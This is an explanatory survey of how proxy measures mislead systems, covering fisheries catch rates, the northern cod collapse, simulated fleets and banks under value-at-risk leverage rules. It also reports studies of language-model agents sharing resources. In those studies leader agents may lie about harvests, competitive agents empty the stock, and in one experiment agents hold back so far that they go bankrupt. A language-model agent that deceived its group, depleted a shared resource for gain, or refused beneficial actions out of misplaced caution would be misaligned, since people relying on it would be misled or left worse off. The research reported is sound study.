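The catch rate, or catch per unit of effort, is the catch divided by the work that went into it, for example tonnes per day at sea. It looks like a better guide than the total catch. Stock assessments commonly assume that it is proportional to the size of the stock, according to *Factors affecting the relative abundance in an overfished stock*, a study of red grouper in the Gulf of Mexico, which adds that the assumption often fails. A common formula for the relation, which also appears in *Joint estimation of crown of thorns (Acanthaster planci) densities*, a study of starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, is

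$$\text{CPUE} = q\,B^{\beta},$$

where $q$ measures how easy the animals are to catch. If $\beta = 1$, the catch rate and the stock fall together. If $\beta$ is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. It is likely when fish gather in dense clusters and boats spend more of their time hauling in fish than looking for them.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta = 0.3$. The catch rate has then fallen by only 19% when half the stock is gone, and by only about half when 90% is gone ($0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.50$).

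Suppose the owners in the earlier fleet example, who agree to stop fishing at half the stock, judge this by their catch rate instead of an old survey. They stop when the rate has halved. If $\beta = 1$ and the stock started at 1,000 tonnes, 500 tonnes are left, which is the most productive level. If $\beta = 0.3$, only 100 tonnes are left. The perception gap alone cuts the sustainable catch from 175 tonnes a year to 63, even though every owner kept the agreement.

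The stock can end up just as low without any misjudgement. Suppose there is no agreement, new boats join as long as fishing is profitable, and a boat breaks even at half the original catch rate. With $\beta = 0.3$, boats keep joining until 100 tonnes are left. Better information does not close this side-effect gap.

### The northern cod

The best-known case of hyperstability is the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992. Catch per unit of effort in the trawler fishery rose during the collapse, and scientists were using this measure in their stock assessments.

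*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* uses research trawls to show how this could happen. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of trawls that caught less than 100 kilograms of cod rose from 76% to 97%, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. But the share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, when it fell to zero. Research vessels sample the whole area, while commercial skippers look for the densest patches. As long as a few of those patches remained, skippers who could find them had good catches even as cod became scarce elsewhere.

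Researchers disagree about what concentrated the fish. Some argue that cold water and a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, drove the cod into the southern part of their range. Others argue that overfishing alone explains the collapse, and the study of the research trawls found that the cod had not shifted south. Dense patches of cod persist under both explanations, so either would explain why the trawlers' catch rates misled people.

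Inshore fishers had better evidence. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* reports that over the 12 years before the closure, their catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets. Traps and gillnets stay in one place, so their catch depends more on how many fish are in the area. These figures probably understate the decline, since the fishers had switched to larger traps and finer meshes and left their nets in the water longer.

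### A simulated fleet under different rules

Researchers can rerun a simulated fishery under a different rule, which they cannot do with a real one. Models of this kind go back to the 1990s. Deadman (1999), in *Modelling individual behaviour and group performance in an intelligent agent-based simulation*, simulated users of a common resource who always switched to the strategy that seemed to be working best, and the groups performed much like groups of people in laboratory experiments. Bailey, Carrella and colleagues (2018), in *A computational approach to managing coupled human–environmental systems*, built POSEIDON, a model of a whole fishing fleet, to test rules.

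The ocean in POSEIDON is a grid. The fish population in each cell grows logistically and spreads to emptier cells nearby. Boats leave from a single port, and each one decides whether to go out, where to fish and what gear to use, without knowing how large the stock is or where the fish are. A boat starts with a random choice and observes its profit. It then repeats the choice, copies a more successful boat in its social network, or tries something else at random. Bailey and colleagues did not program responses to particular regulations, so how the fleet behaves under a regulation comes from boats learning which choices are profitable.

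With no rules, the fleet empties the cells nearest the port and then works its way outwards, because distance costs fuel.

A fleet-wide quota closes the season once the boats together have caught a set amount. The boats learned to race each other for that catch, since a boat that holds back gets less. A fleet-wide quota also works badly with several species. *Chapter 8 Policies*, from a tutorial for the model, gives an example in which the fleet may catch 500,000 units of red fish and 100,000 of blue fish a year, and the season closes when either limit is reached. The boats catch both species indiscriminately, so they fish in short bursts and land only about 100,000 units of red fish, a fifth of the limit.

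Individual quotas give each boat its own share of the total. When boats could trade these shares, the race stopped and the fleet earned more. More efficient boats bought quota from the others, and the fleet shrank if unprofitable boats could leave. According to *Chapter 9 Changing policies within the simulation*, the depleted area around the port also recovers under individual quotas that boats cannot trade.

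When Bailey and colleagues closed part of a simulated ocean to fishing, the boats gathered along the edge of the closed area to catch the fish that swam out. Real fleets do this too, and fisheries scientists call it "fishing the line".

To compare the rules, Bailey and colleagues defined the intended outcome $G$ as the total catch of red fish over 20 years plus the biomass of blue fish left at the end. The boats could sell both species and acted only for profit. An optimisation program searched for the best version of each rule. The scores below are relative to the best fleet-wide quota.

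| Rule | Red and blue fish mixed together | Red and blue fish in separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide quota | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Limited fishing season | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tradable individual quotas | 1.03 | 1.66 |
| Area closed all year | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Area closed for part of the year | 1.48 | 1.54 |
| Best combination found | 1.45 | 1.70 |

Limiting the number of days in the season did no better than a fleet-wide quota in either ocean. Both rules reduce the total catch, but neither gives a boat any reason to avoid catching the blue fish.

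Individual quotas gave boats a reason to avoid blue fish, which helped a great deal when the species lived apart. The quota for blue fish was zero, so a boat that fished where they lived could not sell what it caught there and had to stop fishing for the rest of the season. Other boats learned not to copy it. When the species were mixed, a boat could not avoid blue fish by going elsewhere, and individual quotas had almost no advantage. In other runs, where boats could choose their gear, individual quotas led them to pick gear that caught fewer unwanted fish.

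When the species were mixed, the best rule closed a large area next to the port for 283 days a year. Without the closure, boats fished the nearby cells until hardly any fish were left to breed. The closure spread the fishing out, so the same total stock grew faster. When the species lived apart, the best combination closed the blue fish's waters permanently and allowed 118 days of fishing a year everywhere else.

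These rankings depend on what goes into $G$. In another experiment, large boats competed with small ones that could not travel far. The closed area that gave the highest total catch was far out at sea, which left the small boats to compete with the large ones near the port. The area that gave small boats the highest catch surrounded the port and kept the large boats out. Bailey and colleagues also warn that the program may choose a rule that destroys the stock if the score counts earnings over only a short period. The regulator's score is then a proxy too, like the boats' profits.

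The fleet's reactions persisted when the relevant parameters changed by 20%. But in these tests every boat obeyed the rules, fish prices stayed fixed, and the model did not represent any particular fishery. A later version, calibrated to the groundfish fishery on the US West Coast, best predicted real boats' behaviour when simulated boats chose between exploring and returning to grounds that had worked before. When the simulated boats maximised profit perfectly, the model overestimated profits.

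### The majority illusion

Fishers learn about the stock from each other as well as from their own catch. In many communities a few people are much more visible than the rest, so their behaviour can look like everyone's. Network researchers call this a majority illusion, in which a behaviour is rare in the population but common among most members' contacts.

Schrama, Tilman and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Majority illusion drives the spontaneous emergence of alternative states*, simulated 1,000 users of a shared resource who choose between light and heavy use. Each user sees only what its contacts do. They generated the network of contacts with the Barabási–Albert method, in which newcomers link to existing members with a probability proportional to how many contacts those members already have. As a result, a few users, the hubs, end up with far more contacts than the others.

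The stock $n$ lies between 0 and 1 and moves towards the share $z$ of light users:

$$n_t = n_{t-1} + \frac{\epsilon}{P}\,(z_t - n_{t-1}),$$

with $P = 1{,}000$ users and a speed $\epsilon$ of 0.25. In the long run, the stock therefore equals the share of light users. Light use pays better when the stock is low and others use it heavily, and heavy use pays better when the stock is high and others hold back. With the payoffs in the main runs, the advantage of light use over heavy use works out as

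$$0.3 - 0.25\,z - 0.75\,n.$$

If everybody knew the true values, the population would settle at $z = n = 0.3$, where neither choice has an advantage.

But the users have to estimate both values. At each of 40,000 steps, the program picks a random user, who looks at its contacts' latest choices and forecasts how many people will use the resource lightly. The user has four simple forecasting rules, such as following the recent trend or expecting it to reverse, and mostly relies on whichever has been the most accurate, much like the customers in Arthur's bar. It also infers the state of the stock from its contacts' choices. Then it picks the option that seems to pay better, with some randomness. In effect, a user takes lightly from the resource if fewer than 30% of its contacts do, and heavily if more than 30% do.

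In 100 runs, the stock first approached the full-information level and then moved away from it. It settled above that level in about 65% of the runs and below it in about 35%.

The reason is easiest to see in a very unequal network that Schrama and colleagues describe. Each of its 50 hubs has about 950 contacts, and each of its 950 ordinary users has about 50 contacts, all of which are hubs. If the hubs use the resource heavily, ordinary users see only heavy use, so they expect a depleted stock and use it lightly. The hubs see almost only light use, so they continue to use it heavily. With the payoffs above, the stock would settle near 0.95. If the hubs use the resource lightly instead, the ordinary users all use it heavily and the stock would settle near 0.05.

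The stock ends up abundant when heavy users are visible and scarce when light users are, because people get higher payoffs for doing the opposite of the majority. In a community where people hold back only as long as they believe others do, visible heavy users could easily have the reverse effect, destroying that trust and depleting the stock. Schrama and colleagues mention this possibility, but their main runs do not include it.

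The end state of a run depends on chance. Near the full-information level, about 70% of users are heavy users, so the hubs are more likely to be mostly heavy users than mostly light ones. This makes the abundant state more common. Networks in which the number of contacts varied little had only one end state.

Schrama and colleagues then gave users with more contacts a larger effect on the stock. As their effect grew, the two end states moved closer together, and beyond a critical point they merged at the full-information level. The best-connected users still dominated what most users saw, but they now also dominated the pressure on the stock, so what users saw was accurate. This suggests making the largest users' activities public, so that the most visible users are also the ones with the most impact.

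The remedy closes the perception gap but leaves the side-effect gap. Users with accurate beliefs settle at a stock of 0.3, far better than the scarce state but worse than the abundant state that most of the uncorrected runs reached. In this model, an error in perception often offsets part of the harm that accurate self-interest does. Schrama and colleagues still advise against relying on this error, because the abundant state isn't guaranteed and a government that hides information from resource users may lose their trust.

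### Language-model agents that share a stock

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a stock, such as the fish in a lake. In each round, the agents privately decide how much to take and then discuss what happened. The remaining stock regrows up to a limit, and the run ends if too little is left. Most models of the time emptied the stock, and the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

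*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds leaders and elections to GovSim and calls the result AgentElect. Most runs had eight agents and lasted up to six cycles. The stock starts at its maximum of 100 units. After each harvest, the remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, and the run ends if the stock falls below 5 units. At the average factor of 2, each of the eight agents can take 6.25 units per cycle from a full stock and it will still grow back to 100. Over six cycles, the group would harvest 300 units in total.

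Leaders propose a policy before the harvest. Only they see how much each agent actually took and how much is left, and they may lie when they report to the group after the harvest. Leaders' personalities range from altruistic (putting the group's harvest ahead of their own) to competitive (wanting more than the others get). Prosocial leaders fall in between and care about both their own harvest and the group's. Some groups had the same leader throughout, some elected one every cycle from four candidates, and some had none.

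The results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents, under instructions to be truthful, were as follows:

| Leadership | Total harvest (units) | Cycles survived, of 6 | Runs in which the stock survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Same leader throughout, average of all types | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Same leader throughout, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
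| Same leader throughout, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Across all three models that Faulkner and colleagues tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer.

The true harvest data alone did not prevent collapse, since competitive leaders had the same data and their groups collapsed almost at once. The data may still have helped the other groups, but the experiment cannot show how much, because the data came with a leader's policy and personality.

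Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups that voted. Permanent leaders did worse than elected ones on average because some of them were competitive, so the advantage of elections depends on how many bad leaders the comparison includes. Elections mainly help by letting a group avoid or remove a bad leader. The agents did this well, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

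Whether the stock survives is also an imperfect measure of how well a group did. Larger groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents took all 100 units in the first cycle when they had no leader. Groups whose candidates were mostly altruistic or prosocial kept the stock alive in 80% of runs but harvested only 117 units in total, hardly more than the 100 taken by the groups that destroyed it.

### A stable stock without coordination

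In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reported an experiment in which a stable stock was no evidence of how the agents behaved. They adapted GovSim's set-up for 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four shared a store of materials for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units per period. The store started at 200 units and could hold 300.

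No group's store collapsed. All the Claude groups ended with about 30 units, with almost no variation. The restocking rule produces this number automatically, so the similar results are not evidence of coordination. When a group takes at least half of what is in the store, the rule adds 10% of the gap between what is left and the capacity of 300. If the group takes everything, the gap is 300 and the store gets 30 units. If the group requests more than 30 units in the next period, it empties the store again, and the rule adds another 30. The number 30 is therefore a fixed point, a value that the system keeps returning to.

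Downes and colleagues confirmed this with scripted agents that do no reasoning. Agents that always requested the maximum of 36 units reached a store of 30 in two periods, while those that requested random amounts took four.

The experiment also turned out to contain no common-pool problem. The program granted every request in full, even when the store held too little, so no agent could take anything from another. The store could never collapse, because the rule always added something to it.

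Agents in a third of the groups faced one real danger, which was bankruptcy. Each started with a reserve of 50 units and paid 20 units per period to operate. The units it requested were added to the reserve, and the program removed the agent if the reserve ran out. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to request at least 13.75 units per period on average. Between 22% and 32% of these agents, depending on the model, requested too little and went bankrupt. The 13 Claude agents that failed requested an average of 13.4 units per period.

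Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following a familiar story about sharing resources and overlooked the payoffs they faced. But some restraint was reasonable, because the scenario described a store that others depended on and the agents did not know that their restraint helped nobody. It is harder to explain why they held back so far that they went bankrupt. They also did not always hold back. In the last period, when there was no future supply left to protect, requests from the Claude agents that could not go bankrupt rose about 18 units above their earlier average.

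## Banks that follow measured risk under a capital rule

Banks estimate the risk of their investments from recent price movements. When prices have been calm, measured risk is low, so the capital rule allows a bank to borrow more and buy more. If many banks do this, they push prices up, and when they later have to sell, they drive prices down. The rule can therefore make the whole market more prone to crashes even though it lowers each bank's measured risk.

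### Leverage and value-at-risk

A bank's equity is the value of its assets minus its debts, and its leverage is its assets divided by its equity. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 90 has equity of 10 and leverage of 10. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it loses 10% of its equity.

Volatility is how much a price typically moves, usually measured as the standard deviation of its daily or monthly percentage changes. Banks estimate future volatility from past prices, giving more weight to recent ones.

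Value-at-risk turns this estimate into a possible loss. A bank's 99% value-at-risk over a month is the loss that it expects to exceed in only one month out of a hundred. If price changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, this loss is about 2.33 standard deviations. A value-at-risk limit requires the bank to have at least that much equity. With assets $A$, equity $E$ and measured volatility $\sigma$,

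$$2.33\,\sigma A \le E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{A}{E} \le \frac{1}{2.33\,\sigma}.$$

Allowed leverage is therefore inversely proportional to measured volatility. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) describes this as standard practice in regulation and inside banks. A bank that fears more extreme losses can use a larger multiplier than 2.33, but Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, calculate that even the most extreme symmetric distribution would raise it only to about 7.07. That multiplier would cut allowed leverage by two thirds, but allowed leverage would still double when measured volatility halved.

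Suppose a bank has equity of 10 and assets of 100, and measured volatility is 4.3% a month. Its value-at-risk is about 10, so it is at its limit. Prices then stay stable, and measured volatility halves. The bank's target leverage rises from 10 to 20, so it borrows 100 and buys 100 more assets. A 5% fall in prices would now cost it 10 and wipe out its equity. Before the purchase, the same fall would have cost it 5, or half its equity.

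By its own measure, the bank is no closer to failure than before, because a 5% fall is now a one-in-a-hundred event, as a 10% fall used to be. That measure is correct only if the coming months resemble the quiet ones.

Even a fixed leverage target makes a bank buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. If the original bank's assets rise by 1%, its assets are 101, its equity is 11 and its leverage is about 9.2, so it has to buy 9 more in assets to bring leverage back to 10. After a 1% fall, it has to sell 9. A value-at-risk limit strengthens this effect because a sharp fall in prices also raises measured volatility, which lowers the leverage target. A rule that lowers target leverage when measured volatility rises is called procyclical, and one that raises it is called countercyclical.

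US securities broker-dealers have behaved like this. According to Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), they raised their leverage in the calm years before the crisis of 2007 and 2008, then halved it within a single quarter. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* calls this evidence anecdotal, and broker-dealers are an extreme case compared with commercial banks. Basel II, an international standard for bank capital, encouraged banks to use internal models such as value-at-risk. But Aymanns and Farmer point out that a prudent risk manager would probably use a limit based on such a model anyway, so the regulator is not necessarily responsible for a crash under that limit.

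### A bank that moves the price

Aymanns and Farmer's model has one bank, three stocks and a "noise trader", which stands for all other investors and trades partly at random. They first ran it with a passive bank that never borrowed or sold to adjust its leverage, and stock prices varied only a little. They then ran it from the same starting point with a bank that followed a value-at-risk limit. Prices repeatedly rose gradually and then crashed, and the three stocks moved together. Measured risk was lowest just before a crash.

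A much smaller version of the model shows why. A single bank with fixed equity $E$ owns the only stock, so the price of the stock equals the bank's assets:

$$p_t = \lambda_t E, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is target leverage and $\alpha$ is the bank's appetite for risk, which is 1/2.33, or about 0.43, for the limit above. The bank updates its estimate of volatility by averaging the old estimate with the latest price change:

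$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = (1-\delta)\,\sigma_t^2 + \delta\left(\log\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}\right)^2.$$

The weight $\delta$ is typically 0.1. Since the price depends only on measured volatility, the two equations combine into one:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = (1-\delta)\,\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\delta}{4}\left(\log\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)^2.$$

This equation contains no news, no random shocks and no other traders, and it still produces booms and crashes.

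Measured volatility is high after a crash and declines as the crash recedes into the past. As it declines, the bank's target leverage goes up, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the price can rise by up to 5.4% per step. Under the second equation, a price change in either direction raises measured volatility when it is larger than the current estimate. The price rises are smaller than the estimate at first, so the estimate keeps falling. After a long climb, the estimate is so low that the rises exceed it, and measured volatility goes up. The bank's target leverage then falls, the bank sells, and the drop in price raises measured volatility further.

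The crash is violent because target leverage is very sensitive to price changes when measured volatility is low. Again with $\delta = 0.1$, a 5% price change raises measured volatility from 1% to 1.84% and cuts target leverage by 46%. If measured volatility was already 5%, the same price change leaves it there and the bank does nothing. As the crash continues and volatility rises, each new price change moves the target less, until the selling stops and the next climb begins.

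In this simplified version of the model, the bank's equity never changes, so losses cannot harm the bank, and its appetite for risk does not affect the cycle. The model also cannot distinguish a procyclical rule from a countercyclical one.

### Adding a fund that knows the asset's value

The model in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* corrects these faults and is still fairly simple. It has one risky asset, a bank that borrows, and a fund that does not borrow and values the asset at a fixed $\mu = 25$. Both the bank and the fund hold some cash. Each time step lasts $\tau = 0.1$ years and runs as follows.

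The bank first updates its estimate of volatility as before, but with a memory of about two years. It then sets its target leverage:

$$\bar\lambda = \alpha\,(\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2)^{b}.$$

The small constant $\sigma_0^2$ stops target leverage from becoming infinite when measured volatility is zero. The parameter $b$ determines whether the rule is procyclical or countercyclical. At $b = -0.5$ it is the value-at-risk rule, which is procyclical: halving measured volatility roughly doubles target leverage. At $b = 0$ target leverage is constant. At $b = 0.5$ the rule is countercyclical, and halving measured volatility roughly halves target leverage.

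Next, the bank works out how much to borrow or repay. If its assets are $A_B$ and its equity is $E_B$, it changes its balance sheet by

$$\Delta B = \tau\theta\,(\bar\lambda E_B - A_B),$$

where $\theta$ is its speed of adjustment. In the standard runs $\tau\theta$ is 0.95, so the bank closes 95% of the gap in one step. It also pays dividends to the fund or takes new capital from it to keep its equity near a fixed level, so neither of them ends up with all the money.

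The fund, meanwhile, adjusts the share $w_F$ of its wealth that it holds in the risky asset:

$$w_F(t+\tau) = w_F(t) + \frac{w_F(t)}{p(t)}\Big[\tau\rho\,(\mu - p(t)) + \sqrt{\tau}\,s(t)\,\xi(t)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets makes the fund buy when the price is below 25 and sell when it is above, at speed $\rho$. The second is a random shock, where $\xi$ is a standard normal variable. The size $s$ of the shocks varies so that turbulent periods cluster, as they do in real markets.

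The price then settles where the bank and the fund together want exactly the one unit of the asset that exists. If the bank owns a fraction $n$ of it and keeps a share $w_B$ of its assets in it, and the two hold cash $c_B$ and $c_F$, the new price is

$$p(t+\tau) = \frac{w_B\,(c_B + \Delta B) + w_F(t+\tau)\,c_F}{1 - w_B\,n - w_F(t+\tau)\,(1-n)}.$$

Borrowing by the bank raises the price and repayment lowers it. The bank then uses the new price in its next estimate of volatility, which creates a feedback loop.

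If the bank is tiny, the price settles at 25, or fluctuates around 25 when there are shocks. If the bank is large, price and leverage rise slowly and then crash, about every 15 years without shocks and about every 10 years with them.

Aymanns and colleagues note that this closely resembles the long calm before 2007 and the crisis that followed. The resemblance is weak evidence because they chose the bank's size and risk appetite so that prices would roughly halve in a crash and the cycle would last about ten years. But they took the two-year memory from industry practice. With these settings the bank's leverage is only about 6, while real banks typically have about 20, which they call a clear weakness of the model.

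### Stability, cycles and collapse

Without shocks, the model has a resting point where the price is 25, measured volatility is zero and the bank is at its target leverage. Aymanns and colleagues tested whether this point is stable by calculating how a very small disturbance changes over time. The disturbance dies out if its largest growth factor per step (the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations, in absolute value) is below 1. This holds when leverage at the resting point is below a critical level. Above that level, the market either cycles repeatedly or collapses, with the price heading to zero or infinity.

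The critical level is the same for every value of $b$, so a countercyclical rule does not make the resting point more stable. It mainly changes what happens above that level. Procyclical rules produce cycles over a wide range of leverage, while countercyclical rules mostly go straight from stability to collapse. Under a countercyclical rule, a jump in price raises measured volatility, which allows the bank to borrow and buy more, raising both price and volatility again. Outside shocks matter most for strongly procyclical rules, with $b$ between -0.5 and -0.2, which they make unstable at much lower leverage.

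Aymanns and Farmer had earlier judged countercyclical rules more favourably. In their runs, the bank could have a larger $\alpha$ before the market became unstable, and at low $\alpha$ the cycles disappeared. But the same $\alpha$ gives very different leverage under different rules. At a measured volatility of 5% and with $\sigma_0 = 0$, leverage is 400 times as high at $b = -0.5$ as at $b = 0.5$. Part of the extra stability may therefore have come from the bank borrowing less.

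The later study avoids this problem by comparing rules at the same average leverage of 5.8. Its intended outcome $G$ is to keep the bank's worst trading losses as small as possible at that leverage. Aymanns and colleagues hold leverage fixed because they assume that bank credit is useful to the wider economy, which the model does not include. The best rule depends on the size of the bank:

| Bank's assets as a share of the fund's | Clustering of outside shocks | Best $b$ | Type of rule |
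|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | strong | -0.5 | value-at-risk |
| 10% | weaker | about -0.2 | mildly procyclical |
| 27% | weaker | about 0 | constant leverage |

The first two cases differ in both the bank's size and the shocks, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. The second and third cases differ only in the bank's size.

A tiny bank has no effect on the volatility it measures. Turbulent periods cluster, so recent volatility is a good guide to the near future, and the bank can sensibly cut leverage when volatility rises. A large bank's measurements partly reflect its own trades. This gives it a perception gap, because it takes calm that it helped create as a sign of safety. When it sells, it also lowers the value of everyone else's holdings, which is a side-effect gap. Measured volatility is therefore a reasonable proxy for danger until a large part of the market acts on it,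 as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Slowing the bank's adjustment did much to stabilise the market. The lower the speed of adjustment $\theta$, the more leverage the market could bear before it became unstable. Slowing only the bank's sales also helped. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, a review of research on financial crises, calls slower adjustment the most effective way to stabilise this system, though he co-wrote the 2015 study and so his assessment is not independent. The drawback for an individual bank is that it stays above its own risk limit for longer while prices are falling.

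Aymanns and Farmer tried three other remedies in their model, including a fixed cap on leverage and a longer memory for past volatility. The cap dampened the cycles, but only if it was below the leverage the bank would have chosen anyway. Lengthening the memory made prices steadier up to a point, but beyond that point they became less steady again, for reasons Aymanns and Farmer do not fully understand.

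In the third remedy, a regulator watched prices instead of volatility, raising $\alpha$ after prices fell and lowering it after they rose. The regulator could then tell a boom from a crash, which it could not do from volatility. A moderate response cut price variation by a factor of ten in the best cases. In runs with shocks, it also added small, rapid fluctuations. When the regulator responded too strongly, prices swung almost as much as they had without the policy.

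### When lenders set the limit

Forced selling can cause crashes even if the leverage limit never changes. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) models ten investment funds that borrow from a bank to buy a single asset. Every fund correctly values the asset at $V = 1$ and buys when the price $p$ is lower. A fund with wealth $W$ wants to hold an amount worth $\beta (V - p) W$, where $\beta$, the fund's aggressiveness, ranges from 5 to 50. The bank caps each fund's leverage at $\lambda_{\max}$. With a cap of 10, the most aggressive fund reaches it when the price is 0.2 below $V$.

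If the price falls further, the fund's leverage goes above the cap and the bank makes a margin call, a demand for partial repayment. The fund has to sell when it thinks the asset is cheapest. For every 100 units of assets, a fund at a cap of 10 has to sell 9 after a 1% fall, the same as the bank with a fixed target. Its sales lower the price and can push other funds over their caps.

Without borrowing, price changes in this model were close to a normal distribution. With a leverage cap of 10, both small changes and very large falls became more common. These funds normally steady a market, so crashes in the model don't require irrational traders. The bank's cap is also sensible, because it protects the bank's loan.

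Competition made the problem worse because investors moved their money to the funds with the best recent returns, which in good times were the ones that borrowed most. Average leverage therefore drifted upwards until there was a crash. In one run with a leverage cap of 20, two crashes each wiped out all but the two least aggressive funds.

Aymanns and Farmer consider this model closer to the 1998 near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and their own model closer to the 2008 crisis. The funds in this model borrow to the limit only when the asset is cheap enough, whereas the banks in Aymanns and Farmer's model always borrow to the limit.

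### A test of Basel-type rules

Thurner and colleagues also argued that limits based on volatility make extreme price movements worse. Poledna, Thurner and colleagues (2013), in *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, tested such a limit in an extended version of the model, where funds could also bet on falling prices. They compared a fixed cap, which they call the unregulated case, with a Basel-type cap that shrinks when measured volatility $\sigma$ exceeds a benchmark $\sigma_b$:

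$$\lambda_{\text{allowed}} = \max\left[\lambda_{\max}\,\min\left(1, \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma}\right),\ 1\right].$$

For example, if the maximum is 15 and volatility is twice the benchmark, funds may have leverage of at most 7.5. Poledna and colleagues varied the maximum from 1 to 20 and averaged 100 runs of 50,000 steps for each setting.

At low maximum leverage, the most aggressive fund went bankrupt less often under the Basel-type rule than under the fixed cap. Above a maximum of about 11, it went bankrupt more often, even though the Basel-type cap is never higher than the fixed one. This happens because the Basel-type rule lowers the cap when volatility rises, and if many funds are already at their limit, they all have to sell at once.

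A second effect works more slowly. Under the fixed cap, the funds grew larger and kept the price closer to its true value, which left them fewer chances to buy below that value with borrowed money. When the maximum allowed leverage was high, their average leverage settled at about 1.5 under the fixed cap and about 2 under the Basel-type rule.

The claim that such rules help at low leverage and hurt at high leverage therefore holds for fund failures, but not for every outcome. The bank lost less money under the Basel-type rule than under the fixed cap at every level of maximum leverage, so the rule worked throughout if $G$ is the safety of banks, the main purpose of capital rules. But prices were generally more volatile under the Basel-type rule. The comparison is also partly confounded by interest rates, because funds paid about 0.75% a year above the base rate under the Basel-type rule and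 nothing extra under the fixed cap.

Poledna and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which funds had to buy options that guaranteed repayment of their loans. The bank lost nothing, because the sellers of the options cannot fail in the model. When maximum leverage was high, more funds again failed than under the fixed cap. Volatility made the options more expensive, which forced funds to sell at the same time, much as the shrinking cap did.

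### How much the models can show

All these models have only a few kinds of agent, which follow simple rules, and some of the parameters were chosen because they produce interesting cycles. The crashes may therefore result from these modelling choices and reveal little about real markets.

Poledna and colleagues reply that they kept assumptions about behaviour to a minimum, and that the crucial part, forced selling, is largely mechanical because loan contracts and regulations specify when a borrower has to repay. They also tried other parameter values, although there were too many parameters to test fully. Their reply is a good defence of the forced selling, but a weaker one of the assumption that all funds agree on what the asset is worth. When they gave each fund its own valuation, the funds acted less alike and the quiet periods were less quiet.

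Aymanns and colleagues call their model a "cautionary tale". They say the model makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Basel II-style risk management caused the crisis.

A more specific weakness is that the model uses a single bank to represent all banks, which assumes that they act together. Aymanns and Farmer expected differences between banks to make the market more stable, and they asked when banks would synchronise. Ioffredi, Marmi and Tanzi (2026), in *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics*, partly answer this with a related model of two banks that invest in the same asset. If both banks give the same weight to past volatility, their leverage converges and then moves together, even if one bank is much larger. A single bank can therefore reasonably represent many banks with similar risk models.

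If the two banks have different memories, the larger one mostly determines what happens to both. In one example, one bank has a long memory and the other a short one. The leverage of both becomes irregular once the long-memory bank's share of their combined assets falls below a threshold. Differences between banks can therefore stabilise the market, but only if the banks with long memories are large enough. Ioffredi and colleagues assume that each bank's share of the assets stays constant, which may not hold in a severe crisis.

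Thurner and colleagues attributed both extreme price changes and the clustering of turbulent periods to leverage. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) supports the first claim but not the second. It simulates a market in which traders' orders are matched one by one, and varies how strongly the price is anchored to the asset's underlying value. With a weak anchor, raising leverage made extreme changes much more common. Without leverage, a very large price change was about 90 times as likely as one twice its size, and at the highest leverage it was only about five times as likely. But leverage had almost no effect on clustering, which depended on the weak anchor.

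In his review, Caccioli treats the models of Thurner, Poledna and Aymanns and their colleagues as clear demonstrations that ordinary risk management can destabilise a market under certain conditions. For practical stress tests, researchers now use more detailed models with data on what real banks and funds own. Caccioli reports that these tests can severely underestimate the danger if they ignore assets that different kinds of institution hold in common. He also notes that models of financial crises still lack a direct link to models of the wider economy. Aymanns and Farmer had tried to add one in an unpublished early version of their paper, where banks also lent to firms. In that version, stock market crashes spread to lending and production when the banks' loans and stock holdings were closely enough connected.

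## Research methods and shortcuts that spread because they score well

The boats and banks in the earlier models changed their behaviour to improve a measure. A system can drift in much the same way even if no individual changes their behaviour, provided high scorers replace low scorers and pass on their methods. Science is a plausible case. Universities hire partly on the number of published papers, and most candidates learned their methods from a supervisor. In *Survival of the sloppiest*, Cutts (2026) compares PhD training to a medieval apprenticeship, usually in a group of no more than a dozen people. If careless methods yield more papers, students from careless labs will win more of the jobs and train more of the next generation, even if they all sincerely believe in their methods.

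Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built an agent-based model of how research methods spread because they score well, in *The natural selection of bad science*. In the model, the intended outcome is reliable research and the proxy is the number of publications.

### Labs that inherit their methods

The model has 100 labs. Each has a power $W$, the probability that it finds support for a hypothesis that is true. This covers the whole process from design to interpretation, so it is broader than the statistical power of a test and can be high even in a small study. Each lab also has a level of effort $e$, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives (findings that support a false hypothesis). The false-positive rate is

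$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}.$$

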